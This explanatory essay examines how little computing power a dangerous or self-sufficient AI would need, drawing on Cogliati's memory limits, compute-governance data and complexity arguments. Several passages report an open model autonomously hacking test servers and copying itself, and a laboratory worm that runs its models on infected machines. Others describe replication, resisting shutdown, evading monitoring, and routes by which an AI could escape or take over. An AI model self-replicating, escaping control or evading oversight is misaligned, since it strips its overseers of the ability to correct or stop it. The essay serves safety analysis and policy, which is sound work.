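# How Little Computation a Dangerous or Self-Sufficient AI Would Need

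## What is being measured, and what counts as dangerous or self-sufficient

"Compute" means calculation, or the hardware that supplies it, which varies enormously in speed and storage. The minimum compute for a dangerous AI is the smallest amount of hardware on which some program could cause a catastrophe. For a self-sufficient AI, it is the smallest amount on which a program could keep itself going without people. Nobody has measured either minimum, and guesses range from a 1980s personal computer to a building full of specialised chips.

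How little computation a dangerous or self-sufficient AI needs matters mainly because it affects whether governments could detect one. The research group Epoch AI keeps a public list of 99 large AI data centres, compiled from satellite images and building permits. The largest, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has computing hardware rated at 1,246 megawatts. The city of San Diego draws about 800 on average, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). A site that large is hard to hide, but Epoch's coverage is incomplete below about 100 megawatts, and a gaming PC uses less than a thousandth of a megawatt. Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, reported that about 130,000 of Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics cards had apparently been sold by then, mostly to individuals. If one such card can run an AI capable of starting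 a pandemic, as Byrnes thinks likely, inspecting data centres will not find it.

One reply is that the minimum amount of computation hardly matters, because bigger machines will run smarter AIs, and responsible owners of big machines can use them to protect everyone from careless owners of small ones. Byrnes doubts that they would, since the world's many clever people and powerful institutions have not managed to ban gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous.

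### Units and machines

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on decimal numbers. FLOP measures total work, and FLOP/s (FLOP per second) measures speed. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* likens the total to the distance a car has travelled, so FLOP/s corresponds to the car's speed. Memory is the number of bytes a machine can hold ready for use, and memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second the processor can fetch from it. Parameters, also called weights, are the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. A model with 27 billion parameters, at two bytes each, needs 54 gigabytes of memory just to hold them.

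Creating a model (training) takes far more hardware than using it afterwards (running, or inference). Suppose training takes 10^26 FLOP. An H100, Nvidia's data-centre chip of 2022, performs about 10^15 FLOP/s and would take about 3,200 years. Colossus 2 would take about 19 hours at its peak speed, which no real training run reaches. But training happens once and produces a file, and anyone who has that file needs only enough hardware to run it, which may be one chip.

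Even the training total depends on what one counts. The usual figure covers only the final run of the main training phase, whereas the EU's AI Act also counts fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data. A small model trained on a larger model's outputs seems to have needed little computation only if the larger model's training is left out.

FLOP/s is a poor measure of what it takes to run a model. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the processor reads the weights from memory again. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026) estimates that the processor does only about two operations per byte read. An H100 reads 3.35 terabytes a second, enough for roughly 7 × 10^12 FLOP/s, so more than 99% of its arithmetic capacity sits idle. A model that filled the chip's 80 gigabytes and used all its weights for every token could write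 at most about 42 tokens a second. Operators recover some of the unused capacity by serving many conversations with each read, so dozens of copies of an AI can cost little more to run than one. Memory usually determines whether the chip can run the model at all. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) states that memory capacity sets the minimum hardware that can hold a model.

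| Machine | Year | Speed (FLOP/s) | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commodore 64, home computer | 1982 | 2.5 × 10^4 | 64 kilobytes |
| Cray-1, supercomputer | 1975 | 1.6 × 10^8 | 8 megabytes |
| Raspberry Pi 4, hobby computer | 2019 | 1.4 × 10^10 | 4 gigabytes |
| RTX 4090, gaming graphics card | 2022 | 7 × 10^13 | 24 gigabytes |
| H100, data-centre chip | 2022 | 10^15 | 80 gigabytes |
| Colossus 2, AI data centre | November 2026 | 1.5 × 10^21 | about 100 petabytes |

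The last row is partly an estimate. Epoch AI rates Colossus 2 at 1.475 million H100-equivalents, a unit that Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* defines by the peak performance of one H100. NVIDIA's datasheet lists 1,979 trillion FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, but only for calculations that can skip many zeros; the ordinary figure is half that. Epoch gives no total for memory, so the table uses 80 gigabytes per H100-equivalent. The rows also count different kinds of arithmetic, since the Cray-1 worked on 64-bit numbers and the Commodore had no circuits for decimals and handled them in software. A factor of two or four matters little in a table that spans almost 17 powers of ten in speed and 12 in memory. The last row will go out of date fastest, because Epoch AI finds that the record for the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

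A dangerous program could also run across several machines. A thousand Raspberry Pis have a fifth of an RTX 4090's speed and about 170 times its memory, but how much of that a single AI could use depends on the connections. Large models are already split across several chips, and Ma and Patterson explain that these chips exchange small messages so often that the delay on each message matters more than the bandwidth of the link. Slow machines on an ordinary network would therefore achieve much less than their total speed and memory suggest. Linking them would still help, so anyone who wants to cap the size of a single computer has to set the cap well below the size considered dangerous, by a margin that depends on how many computers people could link.

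### Dangerous in what way?

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for deciding when a model needs extra safeguards, covers "severe harm", which means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to satisfy California and EU law, uses a much lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident. Ordinary software has already exceeded the lower threshold. The 2017 malware NotPetya ran on office PCs and did damage usually estimated at around $10 billion, but people had worked out in advance everything it would do. A definition of dangerous AI therefore has to specify what the AI itself contributes, or almost any computer would meet the minimum.

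OpenAI rates a model "High" for biological weapons if it gives a novice meaningful help towards making a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Without that comparison, a collection of textbooks might qualify. Of the usual definitions, this one probably requires the least compute. The human does the physical work, supplies the money and laboratory, and can wait overnight for an answer, so a slow machine might be enough. The "Critical" level includes a model that, once connected to equipment, completes the whole engineering cycle with no human involved. An AI that could do that could presumably also advise a novice, so the minimum compute for completing the cycle is at least as high as the minimum for advising a novice.

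Large cyberattacks depend more on speed and scale. OpenAI's "High" level for cybersecurity includes automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, and a slow attack gives defenders time to respond. But the attacker need not own the hardware. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, built a laboratory worm that ran its language models on the machines it had infected. Such an attack can therefore start with far less compute than it later uses.

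Taking power is the hardest case to quantify. The top "loss of control" tier in OpenAI's newer framework describes a model that outperforms the most expert humans at most complex projects while evading monitoring. Its opponents would include governments and other AIs on much larger machines, so the compute it needs probably rises with theirs, unlike the compute needed to coach a novice. Byrnes defines "human-level" AI as AI that can invent new science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann could, and he thinks one or a few such AIs could probably arrange a pandemic. Someone who thinks a mediocre graduate student could do the same would conclude that a smaller computer is enough, even if they agreed with Byrnes about hardware.

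### Two kinds of self-sufficiency

Digital self-sufficiency is an AI's ability to keep copies of itself running on existing computers without its developer's help, while people still run the power stations and chip factories. OpenAI's 2025 framework has a similar category, "autonomous replication and adaptation", which covers surviving, copying itself, resisting shutdown and acquiring the resources to continue. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) uses a narrower category, self-replication, in which the AI sets up a complete working replica, with its weights and supporting software, on other machines without supervision.

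A model running on one chip already has the narrower ability. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested a 27-billion-parameter model that anyone can download, running on a single A100 (the H100's predecessor). It copied itself to another machine in a third of the runs in which it did not refuse. The targets were test servers with a deliberate weakness and no defences. A separate, harder test is whether the copies can survive for months while people try to remove them and somebody has to pay for the electricity.

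Physical self-sufficiency means doing without people entirely. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the evaluation group METR, defined it in her newsletter *Planned Obsolescence* in January 2026 as the point at which AIs "could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely" even if every human died. They would have to repair the power grid and the buildings around their chips, and eventually use robots to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and etch new chips. Reaching Cotra's milestone therefore depends on what people have already built and handed over, as well as on the AIs' abilities. An AI with all the necessary skills might still fail if the robots did not exist yet.

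Digital self-sufficiency can be measured by the compute a single copy needs, but physical self-sufficiency depends on the total for a workforce, including the compute needed to control the robots. Byrnes imagines an AI with one solar cell and one remote-controlled robot, which builds a second robot from salvaged car parts, and so on. He concedes that this would not work if each robot needed 10,000 high-end chips to control it.

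In cases between these two kinds, the AI still needs some people. In the 2026 debate *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, discuss an AI population that relies on unskilled workers who wear cameras and take instructions through earpieces. Cotra suggests that thousands of people might be enough, alongside millions of robots. Lee thinks the number is more like tens of millions, because the jobs that robots cannot finish are scattered across the world's mines and telephone poles. Human workers supply their own vision and muscle control, so an AI that uses them needs less compute than one that replaces them. Cotra also thinks AIs could take over the world and hold it while still depending on human labour. An AI must be physically self-sufficient to survive human extinction, but a catastrophe can happen well before it reaches that point.

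### Bounds from below and from above

Fix a task and a deadline. Any given machine then either can run some program that does the task in time, or cannot. If it can, so can any machine with at least as much speed, memory and bandwidth. Somewhere between the Commodore 64 and Colossus 2 there is a boundary, though it is a curve and not a single number, because a program can sometimes recalculate what it has no room to store. Hold everything but memory fixed, and call the true minimum M. A lower bound L and an upper bound U satisfy L < M ≤ U, and the two require quite different arguments:

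- L is a lower bound if every program that fits in L bytes fails at the task.
- U is an upper bound if at least one program that fits in U bytes succeeds.

The first is a claim about all possible programs, and there are too many to try. Even the Commodore's 64 kilobytes can hold 2^524,288 different contents, a number with more than 157,000 digits. The only way to prove the claim is to find something that any successful program must have and show that the machine lacks the memory or time for it. One such argument is that a fluent speaker's vocabulary, with definitions, does not fit in 64 kilobytes.

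These arguments set a lower bound only if the AI must do the task they count. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, once said that a superintelligence could probably fit human-equivalent intelligence, at human speed, on a 286, an Intel processor from 1982. A critic replied that handling live video takes at least a few operations for every pixel of every frame. At a modest 640 by 480 pixels and 30 frames a second, video contains 9.2 million pixels a second, which is about the number of clock cycles a 286 ran each second. The objection seems right for a robot with a camera, but the bound doesn't apply to an AI that handles only text.

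One convincing example is enough to set an upper bound on the computation needed. The best example is a working system, provided it was tested on something close to the real task. A design or an analogy can also serve. For instance, the human brain shows that a physical device with its capacity is enough for human-level thought, but turning that into an upper bound would require a way to estimate the brain's capacity in FLOP/s.

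When a model fails a capability test, that doesn't establish that a dangerous or self-sufficient AI would need more computation than the model used. OpenAI's newer framework treats a one-off test as a floor on what a model can do, because better tools and prompting may get more out of it later. A pass does put an upper bound on the minimum computation needed. Similarly, programmers have had machines as powerful as a Cray-1 for half a century without producing a dangerous AI on one, which is some evidence that doing so is difficult but doesn't prove it impossible.

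Any figure for "the minimum" therefore needs a date. The minimum with today's methods is the smallest machine that can do the task using a program people now know how to make. Researchers can measure it, at least roughly, by testing smaller and smaller models, and it falls as methods improve. The ultimate minimum is the smallest machine that could do the task using any possible program, including those nobody will ever write. No experiment can determine it, and today's figure is only an upper bound. Yudkowsky's remark about the 286 concerns this ultimate minimum. He named a home computer from 1995 for what humans might manage unaided, and guessed that getting close would take a hundred years or a thousand. Byrnes asks about a nearer case, an AI whose makers have had a few years to improve its efficiency after first getting it to work.

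Dangerous AIs that run on little hardware matter even if the first such AI is so wasteful that it barely runs on the largest cluster in the world. One argument for considering only the first is that by the time anyone gets one running on a gaming PC, either the catastrophe will have happened or well-behaved AIs will be there to help. Byrnes gives two reasons to disagree. Far more people experiment on small clusters than on giant ones, so a start-up or a university group might find the crucial method first and get it working on whatever hardware it had. And even with helpful AIs around, it is unclear what happens when the efficient version reaches everyone else. A legal threshold based on today's minimum may work well for the first system but fail for later ones that need less computation.

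## Machines too small to be dangerous: arguments from memory

Josh Cogliati, who posts on the forum LessWrong as jrincayc, has tried to find a computer so small that no program could make it dangerous. His model is nuclear criticality safety, which engineers use to work out whether a given amount of uranium in a given container could start a chain reaction. For computers, he wants a function that takes a machine's architecture, speed and memory, plus the time allowed, and returns either "could take off" or "could not". Even a function that covered only some machines would be useful. "Taking off" means that an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI about as capable as a person at most mental work, becomes independent of the people who run it.

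Cogliati imagines astronomers recovering a damaged alien probe that contains designs for a series of increasingly large computers and programs to run on them. The aliens may be far better programmers than any human, so he needs a lower bound on the size of a dangerous computer that holds however well it is programmed.

### Language and simulation

Cogliati argues that an AI could gain independence by manipulating people, the physical environment or other computers. Manipulating people probably requires some fluency in language, and manipulating the environment requires some knowledge of it and some ability to simulate what will happen next. He argues that a machine with too little memory for either is safe, at least while it has no other computers to take over.

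The Commodore 64 has 64 KiB of memory, or 65,536 bytes. Cogliati puts a typical person's vocabulary at 20,000 words. That leaves 3.3 bytes per word for its spelling, its meaning and a share of the program. One list of 10,000 common English words takes up 75,880 bytes, which is more than the machine's entire memory.

For simulation he considers a cube of particles, ten along each side. Each particle needs nine numbers (three vectors of three, such as position, velocity and force) at four bytes a number, and the program keeps two copies of everything, one for the start of a time step and one for the end:

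10 × 10 × 10 particles × 9 numbers × 4 bytes × 2 states = 72,000 bytes

So even this speck of matter does not fit.

Both calculations somewhat overstate the memory needed. Doug McIlroy's spelling checker for the Unix operating system, written in the 1970s for a computer that gave each program 64 kilobytes, fitted 30,000 words into memory at about 14 bits each. It stored a compressed numerical code for each word, which was enough to recognise a correct spelling but not to produce one, and it stored no meanings. The simulation also needs only 24 bytes a particle if the program overwrites old positions as it goes and recalculates forces when it needs them. A cube 13 particles wide then fits in 64 kilobytes, with 12 kilobytes to spare. But the width grows only with the cube root of the memory, so 2 MiB, 32 times as much memory, would hold a cube only 44 particles wide.

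A more serious problem with the simulation argument is that people rarely simulate particles to manipulate the physical world. Plumbers use rules of thumb, which take up very little memory, instead of simulating water molecules. The argument may well show that a Commodore 64 cannot design new molecules from scratch, but it doesn't rule out most practical work, so the case for the machine's safety depends mostly on the argument about language.

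### From the Commodore 64 to the supercomputer

Cogliati ranks five machines by how safe he thinks they are.

| Machine | His verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Commodore 64 | almost certainly safe on its own | neither language nor simulation fits |
| Cray-1 | probably safe from accidents | half a century of such machines has produced no AGI |
| Raspberry Pi 4 | unknown | it runs some language models, and thousands linked together are probably dangerous |
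| IBM's Watson, 2011 (8 × 10^13 FLOP/s, 16 TiB) | probably dangerous | it could have trained Google's chatbot model LaMDA in under a year |
| Top-ten supercomputer, 2023 (6 × 10^16 FLOP/s, 1,000 TiB) | almost certainly dangerous | it has three times the speed of a human brain, on one estimate |

The first and last machines differ by a factor of 2.4 × 10^12 in speed and about 1.7 × 10^10 in memory. Cogliati admits that the speed gap might seem excessive as a safety margin and says he is not sure how to reduce it. Only the verdict on the Commodore 64 is based on what cannot fit in memory. The others are judgements from experience or analogy, and the one about Watson already applies to machines that people have at home. A single RTX 4090 is almost as fast as Watson, but holding LaMDA's 137 billion parameters would take 23 of these cards at four bytes per parameter, by Cogliati's calculation,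 or six at one byte per parameter.

Cogliati later wrote, in *Use computers as powerful as in 1985 or AI controls humans or ?* (2025), that a limit of 64 KiB would definitely prevent an AGI from gaining independence, and that 2 MiB would very likely do so. Both limits cover all the storage that a program can write to, because a disk drive under the computer's control can serve as slow memory. A cassette recorder doesn't count if a person has to press the buttons. A computer with 512 KiB of RAM and two 720 KiB floppy drives has 1,952 KiB in total, just under the limit of 2 MiB (2,048 KiB).

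Cogliati calculated these figures in a paper called *Memory and FLOPS Hardware Limits to Prevent AGI*. He describes the calculations as back-of-the-envelope and asks others to check them. His proposal that people return to the home computers of 1985 depends on the 2 MiB figure. Commenting as jrincayc, he has also written that an AGI accident was possible by 2010 and perhaps as early as 1985. He was presumably thinking of supercomputers for the earlier date, since they had far more memory than that year's home computers.

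### How much language fits

Running a language model takes very little code. Carlini's *chat gpt 2 in c* presents a program of about 3,000 bytes that runs GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. ChatIOCCC, a similar program published by the IOCCC, a contest for obscure C code, needs a download of about 7 gigabytes of parameters to run. Nearly all the memory therefore goes to parameters, and 64 KiB holds 65,536 of them at one byte each.

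Hobbyists have built models of about that size. *gary-4*, a joke chatbot with 66,000 parameters, responds coherently to the 14 chat prompts in its training and incoherently to anything else. HarryR's *Z80-μLM* fits a chat program, including its weights, into 40 kilobytes for a processor from 1976, though HarryR concedes that it won't pass the Turing test. According to Feedbagel's *Transformer AI Model Successfully Runs on Commodore 64 with 25,000 Parameters*, another developer has a transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, running on an unmodified Commodore 64. It produces one token a minute, so a hundred-token reply would take 100 minutes. None of these programs comes close to fluent English, and Cogliati's 64 KiB limit seems to hold, at least for today's methods.

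The 2 MiB figure is much less secure. In *TinyStories*, Eldan and Li (2023) investigated whether small models write badly because English is hard or because their training texts cover too many subjects. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short stories using words a three- or four-year-old would understand, built around a vocabulary of about 1,500 words, and trained small models on the stories. GPT-4 then graded each model's completions of about 50 unfinished stories. A model with a million parameters scored 6.1 out of 10 for grammar and 4.5 for consistency with the opening. A model with 2.5 million parameters scored 7.2 and 7.1. A version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, trained on ordinary web text, scored only 6.4 and 6.0.

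The 2.5-million-parameter model would take up 1.25 megabytes at half a byte per parameter and fit within Cogliati's limit, though storingparameters this compactly usually reduces quality somewhat. Hackaday's *LLM ported to the C64 kinda* (2025) describes a similar but smaller model, a 260,000-parameter TinyStories model, running on a Commodore 64 with 2 megabytes of added memory.

Grammar needed less capacity than facts or reasoning. The million-parameter model got every factual prompt wrong. In one reasoning prompt, Lily likes cats and dogs, but her mother refuses her request for a dog, so she asks for something else. The 2.5-million-parameter model had Lily ask her mother for a dog again, while a 33-million-parameter model had her ask her father for a cat. The 33-million-parameter model could not fit in 2 MiB at any realistic precision, since each parameter would get about half a bit.

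Models that reply to adults on any subject are larger still. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Micro Language Models Enable Instant Responses*, trained models with 8.8 million to 29.5 million parameters on chat conversations. The larger ones matched several models of 70 million to 256 million parameters at producing short replies, although the AI judge was told not to mark replies down for being short. Even at two bits per parameter, the smallest model would need 2.2 million bytes, slightly more than 2 MiB. Useful conversation seems to take far more memory. Simon Willison, a programmer who tries out new models, wrote in March 2026 that the Qwen 3.5 family "starts to get interesting" at 2 billion parameters, roughly a thousand times as many as fit in 2 MiB at one byte each.

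Those limits apply to present methods, but a counting argument sets a strict minimum for any method. Suppose a task requires correct answers to K unrelated yes-or-no questions. There are 2^K possible sets of answers, but a memory of n bits has only 2^n possible contents. If n is smaller than K, then for most sets of answers, no program that reproduces them fits in the memory. So 2 MiB, or 16.8 million bits, can hold at most 16.8 million unrelated yes-or-no facts. Real facts are related, though, and nobody knows how far a program could compress a subject like chemistry by working out some facts from others.

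Language models store facts less densely than the strict limit allows. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li estimated in 2024 that well-trained models hold about two bits of knowledge per parameter. At one byte per parameter, a 2 MiB model would hold about half a megabyte of knowledge. Compressed text is denser, and 2 MiB can hold roughly 1.4 million words of it, or more than a dozen books.

A dozen books hold far too little for general knowledge, but plenty for one specialism. An AI that advises a novice about a single pathogen doesn't need a 20,000-word vocabulary or any knowledge of history. Cogliati's argument concerns general intelligence, so it doesn't apply to a narrow adviser. However, a stored manual adds little to what the novice could find in a library. The extra help would come from diagnosing what went wrong with a particular attempt, and the smallest models are worst at that kind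 of reasoning.

### Ways around the memory limit

A program can persuade people with much less than fluency. The chatbot A.L.I.C.E. won the Loebner Prize, a contest based on the Turing test, in 2000, 2001 and 2004. It simply matched keywords to a very long list of canned answers (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018, *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*). A later program, Eugene Goostman, convinced 33% of its judges that it was human by posing as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy with poor English.

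A speech synthesiser can also fit in 2 MiB. *saanoTTS* (Thapa, 2026) describes one of 680 kilobytes that runs faster than real time on a microcontroller, though on one measure of quality it scored 2.5, against 4.7 for the larger model it learned from. A fraudster needs only a few victims, and a script read aloud by a synthesiser might be enough to find them. An AI that had to recruit people and direct their work for months would need much more than a script and a voice.

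The argument's bigger weakness is that a small program can use other computers. A program needs neither language nor simulation to spread between machines, and Cogliati acknowledges that viruses have done so for decades. The SQL Slammer worm of 2003 was 376 bytes long and infected about 75,000 servers, most of them within ten minutes. Slammer was not an AI, since it only exploited the same flaw repeatedly until people patched it. But a small program that takes over a large machine can download a large model and run it there. The worm that Guan and colleagues built also relied on its victims' hardware to run its models.

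A small program may not have to capture anything, because it can get help from a bigger computer. Cheng and colleagues designed their models for devices like smartwatches. The model on the watch writes the first four to eight words of a reply while a cloud model with 235 billion parameters, about 8,000 times as many, writes the rest. When 15 people compared these joint replies with replies the cloud model wrote alone, they rated the two equivalent in 49% of cases and preferred the joint version in 28%.

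A memory limit therefore offers a guarantee only for a computer with no connections, and Cogliati's safe world consists of Commodore 64s without a network. Thirty-two of them linked together would have 2 MiB of memory. He suspects that a limit on single machines would need a safety factor of at least a thousand to allow for such clusters. For an unknown program he would even consider a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves, in case the program managed to transmit through the computer's own circuits. He also assumes an ordinary processor, whereas a chip with a language model built into its circuitry could probably do a lot with 64 KiB.

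### Could anyone prove a machine safe?

Physicists can calculate critical masses because they have equations for how neutrons behave. No comparable theory covers programs, partly for a mathematical reason. In 1953 Henry Rice proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. For example, an algorithm that could always determine whether a program will ever do something dangerous could also determine whether any harmless computation finishes. It would only need to check a program that runs the computation and then does the dangerous thing. Alan Turing had already proved that no algorithm can determine, for every computation, whether it finishes.

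Rice's theorem assumes unlimited memory, however, and Cogliati points out that real computers don't have it. A program with n bits of memory and no outside input must either stop or return to an earlier state within 2^n steps, after which it only repeats itself. In principle, a checker could follow the program until it stops or starts repeating.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, explains that an exhaustive search can settle whether a safety property holds for one fixed, finite system, but that the problem is PSPACE-hard in the worst case. This means it is at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and most mathematicians expect such problems to take exponentially long. Chess, for example, is also finite, but its roughly 10^44 positions are too many to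 search.

No algorithm can check all finite hardware at once. This follows from a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. A computation can be described as a grid of time steps and memory cells, so that some finite grid fits the description if and only if the computation finishes. A method that covered grids of every size would therefore solve Turing's halting problem. An AI that can move to new hardware pushes its overseers from checking one machine towards checking all of them, because a certificate for the old machine doesn't cover the next one.

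Gumbau Mezquita concludes that nobody can build a verifiably safe AGI, which is a much broader claim than a limit on small machines requires. The theorems rule out a checker that is right about every program, but they don't rule out proofs about one program, or about all programs below some very small size. Mathematicians use simple idealised computers called Turing machines for such proofs. In 2024 a group of mostly amateur mathematicians used a computer-checked proof to settle which of the 16.7 trillion Turing machines with five states and two symbols eventually halt when started on a blank tape. However, each of these machines takes only about 44 bits to specify, while a Commodore 64 has 524,288 bits of memory.

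Cogliati's function classifies machines, not programs. For a single architecture, with speed and time held fixed, it just compares the machine's memory with one number. No theorem forbids such a function, but nobody knows the number. In *The Fatal AGI Hardware Gap*, a post about the risk that a hardware limit might exclude only the well-behaved AIs, he compares the minimum to a physical constant and accepts that determining it may be impossible.

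Cogliati suggests some safer experiments. One is to find the weakest hardware on which a program can play chess or Go at an expert level. Another uses cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to fixed rules. In one such grid, the body of a machine that can copy itself covers 94,794 cells, or about 36 kilobytes at three bits a cell, so self-copying alone needs little memory. Cogliati is more interested in how much computing power a program needs to invent such a machine under unfamiliar rules. However, successful experiments would give only upper bounds for those particular tasks, and he is looking for a lower bound.

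### Holding an AI to human limits

Trazzi and Yampolskiy propose building an AGI and keeping it safe by restricting it to roughly human limits. They consider more than 10 gigabytes of storage unsafe, because the AI could then keep something like all of English Wikipedia (about 12 gigabytes, compressed) permanently available. Its working memory would hold two or three pointers to longer-term memories, in imitation of the handful of items that people can keep in mind. It would take about 100 milliseconds to process a complex image, and it would take longer to make a decision when the options were more uncertain.

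For storage they would prefer far less than 10 gigabytes, and they mention ten million bits, or 1.25 megabytes. If an AGI could run in that space, Cogliati would be wrong about 2 MiB. But they take the figure from Turing, who wrote in 1950 that engineers could practicably build a store of ten million bits with the techniques of the day. For playing the imitation game well, he said he would be surprised if it took more than a billion bits, which is about 60 times Cogliati's limit.

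A cap on speed is hard to set for a different reason. Trazzi and Yampolskiy cite an estimate that the brain performs at most 10^17 operations a second, but they acknowledge that an AI kept below that figure might still outperform people, because evolution may not have found the most efficient algorithms. Such an AI could be slow and still reason better than any human. It could also buy more computing power online. They would add software barriers, such as encrypting the AI's code or building in a rule against rewriting it. They expect that the AI would fail to talk anyone into removing these barriers, because it would be no cleverer than a person. But by their own account, the hardware limit cannot guarantee that the AI would be no cleverer, and people of ordinary intelligence often persuade each other to do things.

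## Tasks that more computing power does not bring within reach

Some tasks are almost as far out of reach for a building full of chips as for a Commodore 64. The computation they require rises so steeply with the size of the problem that a machine a thousand times as powerful can handle only slightly larger problems. Several writers have concluded that even an artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI far more capable than any human, could not cause a catastrophe by calculation alone. Whether they are right depends on whether a dangerous AI would ever have to do one of these tasks, and on whether better methods could greatly reduce the computation required.

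### Keys, forecasts and molecules

An encryption key is a secret number, and a 128-bit key can take 2^128 values, or about 3.4 × 10^38. Colossus 2 could test 10^18 keys a second if each test took about 1,500 operations. At that rate, trying every key would take about 10^13 years, nearly 800 times the age of the universe, and finding the right one would take half as long on average. The same machine could try every 56-bit key, the longest that US export rules once allowed, in less than a tenth of a second. Each extra bit doubles the work, so the 72 extra bits in a 128-bit key multiply it by 4.7 × 10^21. The search would also need too much electricity. At room temperature, a conventional computer that only counted to 2^128, without testing any keys, would need at least 30 gigawatts for a year, or 24 times the power of Colossus 2.

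In a chaotic system, small errors in the starting data grow exponentially, so imprecise measurement limits prediction even when computing power is plentiful. The research group AI Impacts gives an example in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*. A ball bounces without friction between three round disks, each with a radius R of 2 cm and at least L = 5 cm from the others. If the ball's path misses the centre of a disk by a distance b, the ball strikes at an angle θ, where b = R sin θ, and turns through 2θ. A small error in b therefore changes the ball's new direction by at least 2/R times that error. Over the distance L to the next disk, the error grows by a factor of at least 2L/R, which is 5.

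Twelve bounces multiply the error by 5^12, or about 244 million. An initial error the width of an atom grows to 2.4 cm, more than the radius of a disk. Predicting one more bounce would require knowing the starting position five times as precisely. Quantum mechanics rules that out, because fixing the ball's position more precisely makes its velocity less certain.

Weather works similarly, though the errors grow more slowly. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) finds that errors in AI weather forecasts double in about 33 to 37 hours. Forecasting one more day therefore requires starting data about 1.6 times as precise, and forecasting ten more days requires data roughly 100 times as precise. The real requirement is higher, because errors in small features such as single clouds grow much faster and then spread to larger ones. Past some point, better data barely extends the forecast,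 and meteorologists have long put the limit at about two weeks.

In quantum chemistry, the limit is computation itself. To predict how a molecule behaves, chemists have to work out the arrangement of its electrons, each of which repels all the others. CCSD(T), one of the most accurate methods in regular use, takes time proportional to the seventh power of the molecule's size, so doubling the size multiplies the time by 128. If one molecule takes an hour, a molecule twice as large takes more than five days, and one eight times as large takes about 240 years. Colossus 2 is roughly 20 million times as fast as an RTX 4090, but even if its chips shared the work perfectly, it could handle a molecule only 11 times as large as the RTX 4090 could in the same time.

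| Task | How the requirement grows | What a thousandfold increase buys |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing a key | tests double with each bit | 10 more bits |
| Predicting pinball | precision rises 5 times with each bounce | 4 more bounces |
| Forecasting weather | precision rises 1.6 times with each day | two more weeks at best, probably far less |
| Accurate quantum chemistry | computation rises 128 times when size doubles | a molecule 2.7 times as large |

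The same arithmetic applies to reducing computing power. If a treaty cut every computer to a thousandth of its power, the longest key its owner could guess would be only ten bits shorter. Tasks like these therefore don't help decide how small a computer must be to be safe, because large and small computers both fail at them. If a catastrophe depended on such a task, the task's difficulty could still reassure people about computers of every size.

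### Designing a weapon by calculation alone

In 2023 a computational physicist who writes as titotal argued that an AI could not design radically new technology purely by simulating it. The main example was the band gap, a range of energies that electrons in a material cannot have, which determines, for example, the colour of an LED. An exact calculation is infeasible even for table salt, because describing 28 electrons on a grid of just ten points in each direction takes 10^84 numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

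Physicists use approximations instead. In titotal's illustration, a quick method called LDA takes a minute for 100 electrons on a 128-core computer, 16 hours for 1,000 and two years for 10,000. A more accurate method called GW takes 100 minutes, two years and 19,000 years for the same numbers of electrons. LDA often gets the band gap wrong by a factor of two or more. Even the full version of GW is off by 8% for diamond's band gap and 11% for zinc oxide's, so nobody can promise an answer within 1% for an arbitrary material.

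titotal then applied this to a scenario of Yudkowsky's. An AI emails DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins, persuades someone to mix them, and so obtains microscopic factories that build a weapon able to kill everyone at once. titotal divided the plan into five steps and considered whether an AI could do each within a few attempts and with almost no experiments. Fooling the laboratory looked easy. Designing the first factory looked unlikely, because an uncertain prediction of each protein's shape would feed into even less certain predictions of how it would behave. titotal put the chance that at least one step was out of reach above 99%, while stressing that the verdicts on the steps were guesses and that other plans for taking over the world might still work.

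Critics replied by citing protein folding. In 1998 Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved that finding a protein's best shape is NP-hard, even in a simple model where the protein lies on a grid. Roughly, this means that a fast method for every case would also solve a huge family of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Yet AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind announced in 2020, predicts the shapes of many natural proteins to nearly experimental accuracy, often in minutes on one graphics card. It was trained on about 170,000 structures that biologists had already determined, and it compares each protein with its evolutionary relatives instead of simulating the folding. titotal answered that folding had turned out easier than people thought, and that other problems might not.

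Since then, machine learning has made some progress on titotal's own subject. Microsoft's Skala, a neural network from 2025, predicts the energy needed to pull small molecules apart about as accurately as far slower methods. But its developers trained it on a large set of those slow calculations, so much of the hard computation was done in advance. An AI designing a microscopic factory would have no such examples to learn from. titotal's argument seems strongest for inventions unlike anything in the existing data, and much weaker for variations on things biologists already understand.

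Some of titotal's examples concern missing information, which no computer can make up for. In one, an AI has to guess an employee's password on the first try after a week of chatting with them. If the password is the name of the employee's first cat, and a stranger named the cat, the chat log probably contains no clue. One reader replied that they had tried to guess about ten passwords in their life and got two right on the first try. Another pointed out that an AI would look for a bug in the lock instead.

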